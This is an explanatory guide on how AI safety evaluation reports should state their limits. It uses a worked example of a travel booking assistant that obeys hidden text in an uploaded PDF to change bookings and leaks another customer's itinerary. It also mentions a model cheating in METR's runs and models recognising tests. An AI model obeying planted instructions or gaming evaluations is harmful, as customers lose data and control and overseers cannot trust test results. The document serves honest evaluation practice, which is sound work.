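Readers can't judge the importance of a redacted passage, so they need a statement from someone who has seen it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, has one at the top. In this "redaction summary statement", METR writes that, except where it notes otherwise in the report, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

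According to a METR footnote, the companies could remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR noted this only if it considered the removal highly relevant. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note or a "qualified" statement. A company could also have left the project silently before approving any disclosures. Readers therefore can't learn from the statement whether another company began and withdrew, and the statement can't cover anything the companies never showed METR.

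When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it saw the full text and assessed the redactions by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report. It accepted all five redactions on balance but suggested a fuller label for one, which was attributed to "public safety reasons" but also concerned operational security. METR added that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2025) also found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

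Listing the kinds of material removed also helps readers judge whether a claim of "no effect on our conclusions" is plausible. In a comment on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, for example, Sato listed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report.

The travel testers could write, "At the company's request, we removed the wording of the hidden text. This does not change our conclusions." If they had removed the database entries, they would have to add that readers can no longer check the second finding.

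A report that cites an attestation should give the developer's exact statement, its date, what the testers did to check it and which conclusion depends on it. Suppose that on day 10 the travel company states in writing that the email tool sends only to the address on the customer's account. The testers should introduce this with "the company stated", because "the company confirmed" might make readers think that somebody had checked. The email tool remains blocked because the testers still haven't tried it.

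Unverified information from a developer can also affect a conclusion less visibly. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half its attempts. The estimate depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. It was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

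METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. It named both in the same sentence as the conclusion, so a reader who doubts OpenAI's scores can immediately see that the conclusion depends partly on them.

### Where to put each limit

A limit that changes the conclusion should appear beside it, preferably in the same sentence. Limits that affect only one finding, such as "PDF files only", go with that finding. The full coverage table comes after the conclusion and findings.

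Testers can decide where to report a gap by imagining the worst plausible result the missing test could have produced. If that result would change the conclusion, the gap belongs at the top. METR sorts its disagreements with Anthropic in a similar way. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion, a significant one creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the key conclusion, and a critical one, of which METR found none, is likely to change it.

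When auditors qualify or disclaim an opinion, they use the heading "Qualified Opinion" or "Disclaimer of Opinion", so readers see immediately that something is unusual. The auditing standard doesn't allow them to qualify an opinion with "subject to", on the grounds that the phrase is neither clear nor forceful enough. "Subject to the usual limitations of AI testing" is weaker still, because it doesn't name a limitation.

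Apollo's summary appears on page 119 of Anthropic's system card, which has more than 200 pages. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the outcome is "buried as a procedural footnote". That is a little unfair, since the summary has its own heading and Anthropic states there that the testing was inconclusive. But in the abstract, Anthropic calls the model "well-aligned" and mentions evaluation awareness only as one of the topics studied. A model's ability to recognise tests affects how much confidence readers can have in that description, so Anthropic should have mentioned it as a limit in the abstract.

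METR puts its note on independence in a better place, at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. But it leaves one of the note's most useful sentences to a footnote, where it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### A one-page report for the travel assistant

A hurried team might write this:

> *Safety evaluation of the booking assistant*
>
> We evaluated the assistant comprehensively over ten days. It performed well in most areas. In rare cases, it disclosed itinerary details during very long conversations, and it occasionally followed instructions in uploaded files. We found no problems with refunds, booking search, French, email, voice or the mobile app. The company confirmed that the email tool sends only to the customer's own address. Customers can delete their data on request. Subject to the usual limitations of AI testing, the assistant will be safe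 to release once the company fixes the two issues above.

Much of this is literally true. The testers found no issues with email, voice or the mobile app because they didn't test them. "Rare" replaces 4 of 60, and "occasionally" replaces 7 of 40. The disclosure also appeared in new sessions with memory on, so "during very long conversations" is too narrow. The only evidence for the sentence about deleting data is the word "deleted" on a screen. The last sentence is an approval of the repaired assistant, but nobody has tested that assistant or defined the standard for approving it.

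A corrected version could read as follows:

> The booking assistant disclosed another customer's itinerary and changed bookings without permission. We give no overall judgement of its safety, even if the company repairs both faults, because we could not test the email tool and did not test the mobile app, the voice interface or the nightly jobs that change bookings. Two outside testers spent ten working days looking only for disclosure of other customers' data and for unauthorised actions. The table lists the versions, settings and dates. The assistant printed another customer's itinerary in 4 of 60 chat conversations in English. When we continued one of the four, it did so in 8 of 10 runs. In fresh sessions it did so in 0 of 10 runs with memory off and 3 of 10 with memory on. We do not know whether the conversation, the memory or both caused the disclosure. The assistant also obeyed hidden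 text in an uploaded PDF and changed a booking in 7 of 40 runs, and the booking database confirms the changes. When we repeated one of these runs ten times, it changed the booking in three. We did not try other file types. The assistant requested no improper refund in 50 attempts, obeyed no planted instruction in 30 booking searches and disclosed no itinerary in 20 runs in French. These results cover only our own attempts, and the assistant may have recognised them as tests. Hidden text in a PDF might also make the assistant email an itinerary to a stranger, but we could not test this because we asked for an email login on days 1 and 4 and received none. On day 10 the company stated that the tool sends only to the address on the customer's account, which we have not verified. We ran out of time for voice, left out the mobile app because we assumed, without checking, that it works like the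 chat window, and learned of the nightly jobs on day 9. The payment sandbox was down, and the vendor declined to switch off its input filter. The deletion tool returned "deleted" 15 times, but we could not see whether the data left the database. Further testing needs an email login, access to the database, a working sandbox, and time for the nightly jobs, voice and the mobile app. The company paid for this work and checked the report for factual errors. At its request, we removed the wording of the hidden text, which does not change our conclusions.

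The second version is about four times as long and still fits on a page. The conclusion uses "could not" for the blocked surface and "did not" for the untested ones, so the manager can tell which gap requires access from the company. The conclusion's second sentence includes its reason, so anyone who quotes only that sentence will quote the reason too.

### Objections to publishing the limits

Lists of limits often turn into boilerplate. In AISI's paragraph on Claude Opus 4.6, the warning that the model may misbehave in extremely rare cases would fit almost any evaluation. The statement that AISI tested no route to harm other than sabotage of safety research is much more informative. If a limit would fit unchanged into a report on a different system, testers can make it more specific or move it to an appendix. Standard wording can still be useful, and auditors aim for it partly because it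 makes unusual circumstances easier to spot.

A list of gaps might also help attackers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default but may withhold dangerous datasets, attack methods and test questions that developers could train on. The public can get a version that informs readers without aiding misuse. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full details to fix the problems. Even the public version should state the evaluation's limits and describe the withheld material in general terms.

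On this approach, the travel testers would withhold the wording of the hidden text but publish the fact that nobody tested the email tool, since an attacker can try that tool without reading their report. It is harder to decide whether to disclose that nobody tested a PDF and an email together, because the testers have shown that the PDF step works and disclosure would point attackers to the email step. They could give the company a fixed period to test and repair the combination before publishing that detail. Until then, the public version could say that one route from an uploaded file to an outside action remains untested.

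Developers may withdraw access if an evaluator reports limits they don't want published, and this objection has only a partial answer. METR depends on good relationships with companies, and it sometimes left unflattering claims out of its *Frontier Risk Report* when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Financial auditors are in a stronger position because the law requires many companies to have their accounts audited, while the companies in METR's pilot could leave whenever they liked.

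Developers can avoid some published caveats by giving testers more access. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the broader analysis and deeper access in its risk assessment let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Similarly, a developer that dislikes the caveat about the email tool can give testers a login so they can test it. This incentive works only if someone whose opinion matters to the developer, such as a customer or regulator, reads the caveat. Testers should also secure the right to publish the limits of their evaluation before they start, when refusing the job is still easy. If they later withdraw or decline to give an assessment, they can say so publicly, as Apollo did.

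The last objection is that readers ignore long caveats, which is a good reason to keep the important ones short and put them in the conclusion itself. A journalist or sales team can still drop a caveat by quoting only half the sentence. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that even readers who see the original and restricted claims side by side have to notice that the restricted one is weaker. Before publication, testers can check whether the limits are clear by giving the page to someone who wasn't involved and asking what they learned about the email tool. If the answer is "they found no problems", the wording needs more work.

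## Checking someone else's report against reporting standards

Suppose the travel company repairs both faults, has a second team test the assistant, and sends the new report to a hotel group that wants the assistant on its own website. The manager who has to decide cannot run any tests herself. She has four pages and an appendix, and the summary reads:

> The repaired assistant does not disclose other customers' data. We could not reproduce the earlier disclosure. The assistant resisted all hidden instructions in uploaded documents. Its email tool sends only to registered addresses. As with any evaluation, these results may not hold in every situation.

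All five sentences sound equally reliable. To find out which ones are, she has to read the appendix first and then return to the summary.

### A check in six steps

1. Find the list of surfaces. The appendix names eleven. The first team's table had twelve lines, and the nightly jobs that rebook customers are missing from the new list. If a report has no list, a reader can make a rough one from the product's help pages.
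2. Count the surfaces with no status. Six of the eleven have a result, two have the words "no access", and three (voice, the mobile app and French) have an empty cell. The manager counts those three as unknown, along with the nightly jobs.
3. Look for reasons and dates. "No access" has no date beside it, so the team may have asked for the email login on the first day, on the last day or never. The dates of the runs matter too, because a run from before the repair is no evidence about the repaired version.
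4. Match each conclusion to the surfaces behind it. Beside each sentence of the summary, the manager writes down the tests that support it. For the first sentence she finds 90 clean runs, all sent straight to the vendor's model. Nothing connected that model to the booking database, so it had no customer data to disclose.
5. Look for run counts and session conditions. The sentence about the earlier disclosure has neither. The first team saw no disclosure in fresh sessions with memory off, so if the second team used only those, it could easily have seen nothing even if nobody had repaired anything.
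6. Separate what the testers verified from what somebody told them. A footnote to the sentence about email reads "based on information from the company". The sentence is therefore an attestation, and it concerns a tool the team never reached.

Testers can make a report easier to check by listing the sources of its results. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, lists its own evaluations and the developer's self-reported results as sources near the start of its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Without such a list, readers have to watch for sentences like "the fix was confirmed", which leave out who confirmed it.

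| Sentence in the summary | What the manager found | What she can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure of other customers' data | 90 runs on the vendor's model alone | Nothing about the assistant |
| Earlier disclosure not reproduced | No count and no session conditions | Nothing, until the team supplies both |
| Resisted all hidden instructions | 0 of 60 runs with the first team's PDFs, in the chat window, after the repair | The assistant is now much less likely to obey those PDFs |
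| Email tool sends only to registered addresses | A statement by the company; "no access" in the appendix | The company's word |
| Results may not hold in every situation | No surface, number or condition | Nothing |

The third sentence is well supported. Before the repair, the assistant changed a booking in 7 of 40 runs, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 0.1% of the time. "All hidden instructions" is still too broad, since nobody tested spreadsheets. But the manager has one good result that she could not have identified from the summary.

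She can now send the travel company specific questions. How often did the team try to reproduce the disclosure, and in what kind of session? Did anyone test for disclosure with the booking tool connected? What happened to the nightly jobs? If the company doesn't answer, she can refuse the assistant or ask for a version without the email tool and the nightly jobs. Removing those would not deal with the disclosure, which needs a new test.

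The check shows only whether the conclusions follow from the reported evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, says that reviewers who work from documents see how a system is meant to work rather than how it operates. They also miss errors that arise only while the tests are running. If the second team's grader had overlooked every changed booking, the report would still show 0 of 60. Repeating the tests could reveal such an error. The Forum says assessors who do this usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. But they may need a nearly identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules, which a hotel group is unlikely to get.

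A reader who compares two products can also penalize the more honest testers. A report with nine admitted gaps looks worse than a report with none, even if the second team left out just as many. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem when grading evaluation reports. Writers who stated that nobody had reviewed their work, and justified this, received full marks for that item because the grade measured openness, not the quality of the testing. The hotel manager can likewise check first whether the testers explained their gaps, then decide whether she can accept them.

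### Signs of trouble

Readers can easily miss that a conclusion about a whole system rests on tests of the model alone, especially when the product and the model share a name. Official templates may not prevent this. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft NIST published in July 2026, provides templates for describing datasets and models. It doesn't cover whole systems, or even the filters that check a model's output, because Amironesei and Dunietz found no principled basis for including some components and excluding others. A vendor could therefore complete the model template correctly without telling a buyer anything about the filters or tools. If a report names a model version but no harness, tools or filters, the reader should assume that the testers examined only the model.

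"Could not reproduce" means little without the number of reruns. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of runs, three independent reruns will miss it 73% of the time, and thirty will miss it 4% of the time.

A low score on a test of dangerous ability is hard to interpret if the report doesn't state which safeguards were on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers who publish only results with safeguards on make the model look less dangerous than it might be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

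Results from a well-known test can mislead if the testers changed its format. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no more capable. When SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so OpenAI was hardly concealing anything. But a reader of the report could not have known that the easier version might hide a difference between the models.

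A reader can also look for flaws in the report's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum lists several common flaws in arguments for safety, including selective use of favourable data, overconfidence about what attackers cannot do, and treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence". A report on the travel assistant would make the last mistake if it argued that no disclosures had happened because no customer had complained of one. A customer whose itinerary went to a stranger would probably never find out. The Forum also warns of circular arguments. A team would be making one if it claimed that a filter catches every harmful message because the filter's own log lists no misses.

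A generic paragraph on limitations is a weaker warning sign, because careful teams sometimes include one out of habit. It becomes a problem when the report mentions limits nowhere else. Staufer and colleagues found large differences even among reports that discussed limits seriously. The report on Cohere's Aya model covered the limits of its prompts, how well results transfer between languages, and whether its tests can be reproduced. A 2024 OpenAI system card covered only limits on what the company had evaluated, such as classified information, and not weaknesses in its procedures.

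None of these signs proves bad faith. The missing count may be in a longer version of the report that the company can send on request, so it is worth asking for it before drawing a conclusion.

### What reports usually leave out

Readers can judge an omission better if they know how common it is. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between October 2023 and February 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report on nine items, giving 0 if the information was absent, 1 if it was minimal and 2 if it was comprehensive.

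Limitations received the highest average of the nine, 1.30. Eighteen of the 20 reports discussed them, eight comprehensively, but usually in general terms and without connecting them to particular choices of method. Access and resources averaged only 0.35. Thirteen reports gave no information on these, and none gave a full account. Integrity, which covers how the developer chose and paid the evaluators, averaged 0.15, and seventeen reports gave no information on it.

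Most writers acknowledged that their results had limits, but few explained how much of the system they had been able to use, which is discouraging for a reader who wants to know what the testers could not reach. Some later evaluators have done better, such as METR, which listed what OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the averages may not describe current reports. Scores also varied within companies. Google DeepMind's four documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how much its next report will contain.

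Reed and colleagues looked at fewer reports in more detail. In October 2025 they checked three model reports from that spring against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two analysts independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, and the companies could object before the results became final.

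At least one report satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of those fully. No report satisfied the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing in full how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what result would prove the conclusion wrong. Reporting on individual benchmarks met fewer criteria than these combined figures. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one of its benchmarks and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

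Each company included something that the others left out. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test, which the other two did not, but it omitted the human expert scores that they reported. Its chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

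The comparison covers three reports that companies wrote before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed, so companies that published less would presumably have scored lower.

The largest survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), used software instead of human readers. It combined public records covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It treated each combination of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method as one case, and checked whether the record included basic settings such as the temperature and the prompt template. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. For the typical benchmark, the records filled 10.7% of the fields in the paper's scheme.

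They also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups. Some of those differences may come from different settings, but readers often cannot check this because the settings are missing. In a guide for policymakers, the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, says to read a company's score as "a claim, not an audited fact".

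The 96.5% figure probably overstates how much companies withheld. Ghosh and colleagues take their data on test runs from a community database, so a setting printed in a company's PDF could count as missing if nobody had entered it. When they compared developers' and third parties' results for the same tests, the developers' records had 0.0% of the settings and the third parties' records had 16.6%. The 0.0% may result from how the data reached the database as well as from what the developers disclosed. The benchmarks also include mathematics and programming, so the figures describe AI evaluation in general, not safety testing specifically.

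Reports so often leave out settings and access details that a reader shouldn't treat a single omission as evidence that somebody is hiding a bad result. The omission still weakens any conclusion that depends on the missing detail.

### What the main templates require

The travel company might reply that its testers followed a recognised template. The hotel manager would learn something from that about the tests they ran, but little about the tests they didn't run. None of the main templates appears to require testers to distinguish between what was blocked, what was untested and what could not be determined.

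Audit Cards comes closest to covering what an evaluation could not test. Staufer and colleagues want auditors to state their assumptions, justifications and limitations throughout, and to report their access to the system, computing power, time and funding. An auditor who does this properly will reveal many of the surfaces they were blocked from testing. But a paragraph on "limitations" can mix a login the auditor was refused with a feature they forgot to test and a question that could not be answered.

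STREAM is more exact about the tests it covers. Its 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, include the model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the score. Reed and colleagues applied the criteria for individual tests to each benchmark a developer had reported. A benchmark that nobody ran can't be graded this way, so a developer could meet all of those criteria for one test and leave out ten others.

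STREAM also uses "attestation" in a different sense. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues advise the developer to show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and to print that body's statement. An outsider who has seen the evidence signs this kind of attestation, whereas the travel company makes its own statement about the email tool, so readers should check who signed.

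Evaluation Cards has no compulsory fields. Its software marks missing information automatically, which saves readers some work, but Ghosh and colleagues included only items likely to appear in published material, and a developer's refusal to provide a login seldom does. The software cannot distinguish a setting that the testers forgot to record from one that the developer would not disclose.

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to acknowledge what they excluded, document known limitations, keep full logs and report uncertainty. If a model mentions that it may be being tested, evaluators should report this beside the result. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it offers little direct help to someone reading another team's report.

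The network also describes a requirement in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter, model evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the set-up should not distort the result, the result should carry over to real conditions, and others should be able to reproduce it. A developer could meet all three requirements for every test it ran without telling readers which tests it did not run. Before the final version of the code appeared in July 2025, Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 governance frameworks and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting.

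NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks of language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it is a voluntary document, released as an initial public draft in January 2026 with comments open until 31 March. No final version seems to have followed. CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote it, now appears to be called CAISSI, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* expands as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A final version could therefore appear under either name.

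Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's reporting practices as covering statistical uncertainty, the sharing of details and data, and qualified claims. The Princeton researchers want the guidance to add that a single run cannot establish reliability. They point out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks in each run. Users can avoid the tasks that go wrong only with the first model.

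| Template | What it covers | What it asks about limits | Closest match to separate statuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards by Staufer and colleagues, April 2025 | AI audits in general | Limitations, access and resources | The access entry can reveal blocked surfaces |
| STREAM by McCaslin and colleagues, August 2025 | Chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports | Active safeguards, run counts, uncertainty | The safeguards entry shows whether testers saw the unprotected model |
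| Evaluation Cards by Ghosh and colleagues, June 2026 | Published benchmark results | Nothing compulsory; software marks missing fields | A missing field, whatever the reason |
| Guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026 | Automated tests, largely of ability | Excluded aspects and known limitations | "Excluded aspects" covers some untested matters |
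| NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | Automated benchmarks | Uncertainty, shared details, qualified claims | A qualified claim can name a gap |
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3 | Evaluations of general-purpose models | Validity and reproducibility | None in these three requirements |

The missing distinctions are understandable, because several of these templates are for benchmarks, which seldom need them. A team that puts 200 multiple-choice questions to a model either has access to the model or doesn't, and the transcript contains the whole answer. Separate statuses matter much more when a system can send emails, remember customers and work overnight. But STREAM's first version leaves out red-teaming, and the network's guidance leaves out both red-teaming and tests of agents, so the gaps in the templates are largest for systems like these.

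Testers who have to follow one of these templates can still add a coverage table under the most relevant heading, such as "limitations" in an audit card. The hotel group can also ask for the table before it pays for or accepts a report. The manager would get more of what she needs by asking for "a status, a reason and a date for every surface, including the nightly jobs" than by asking for a report that follows STREAM.
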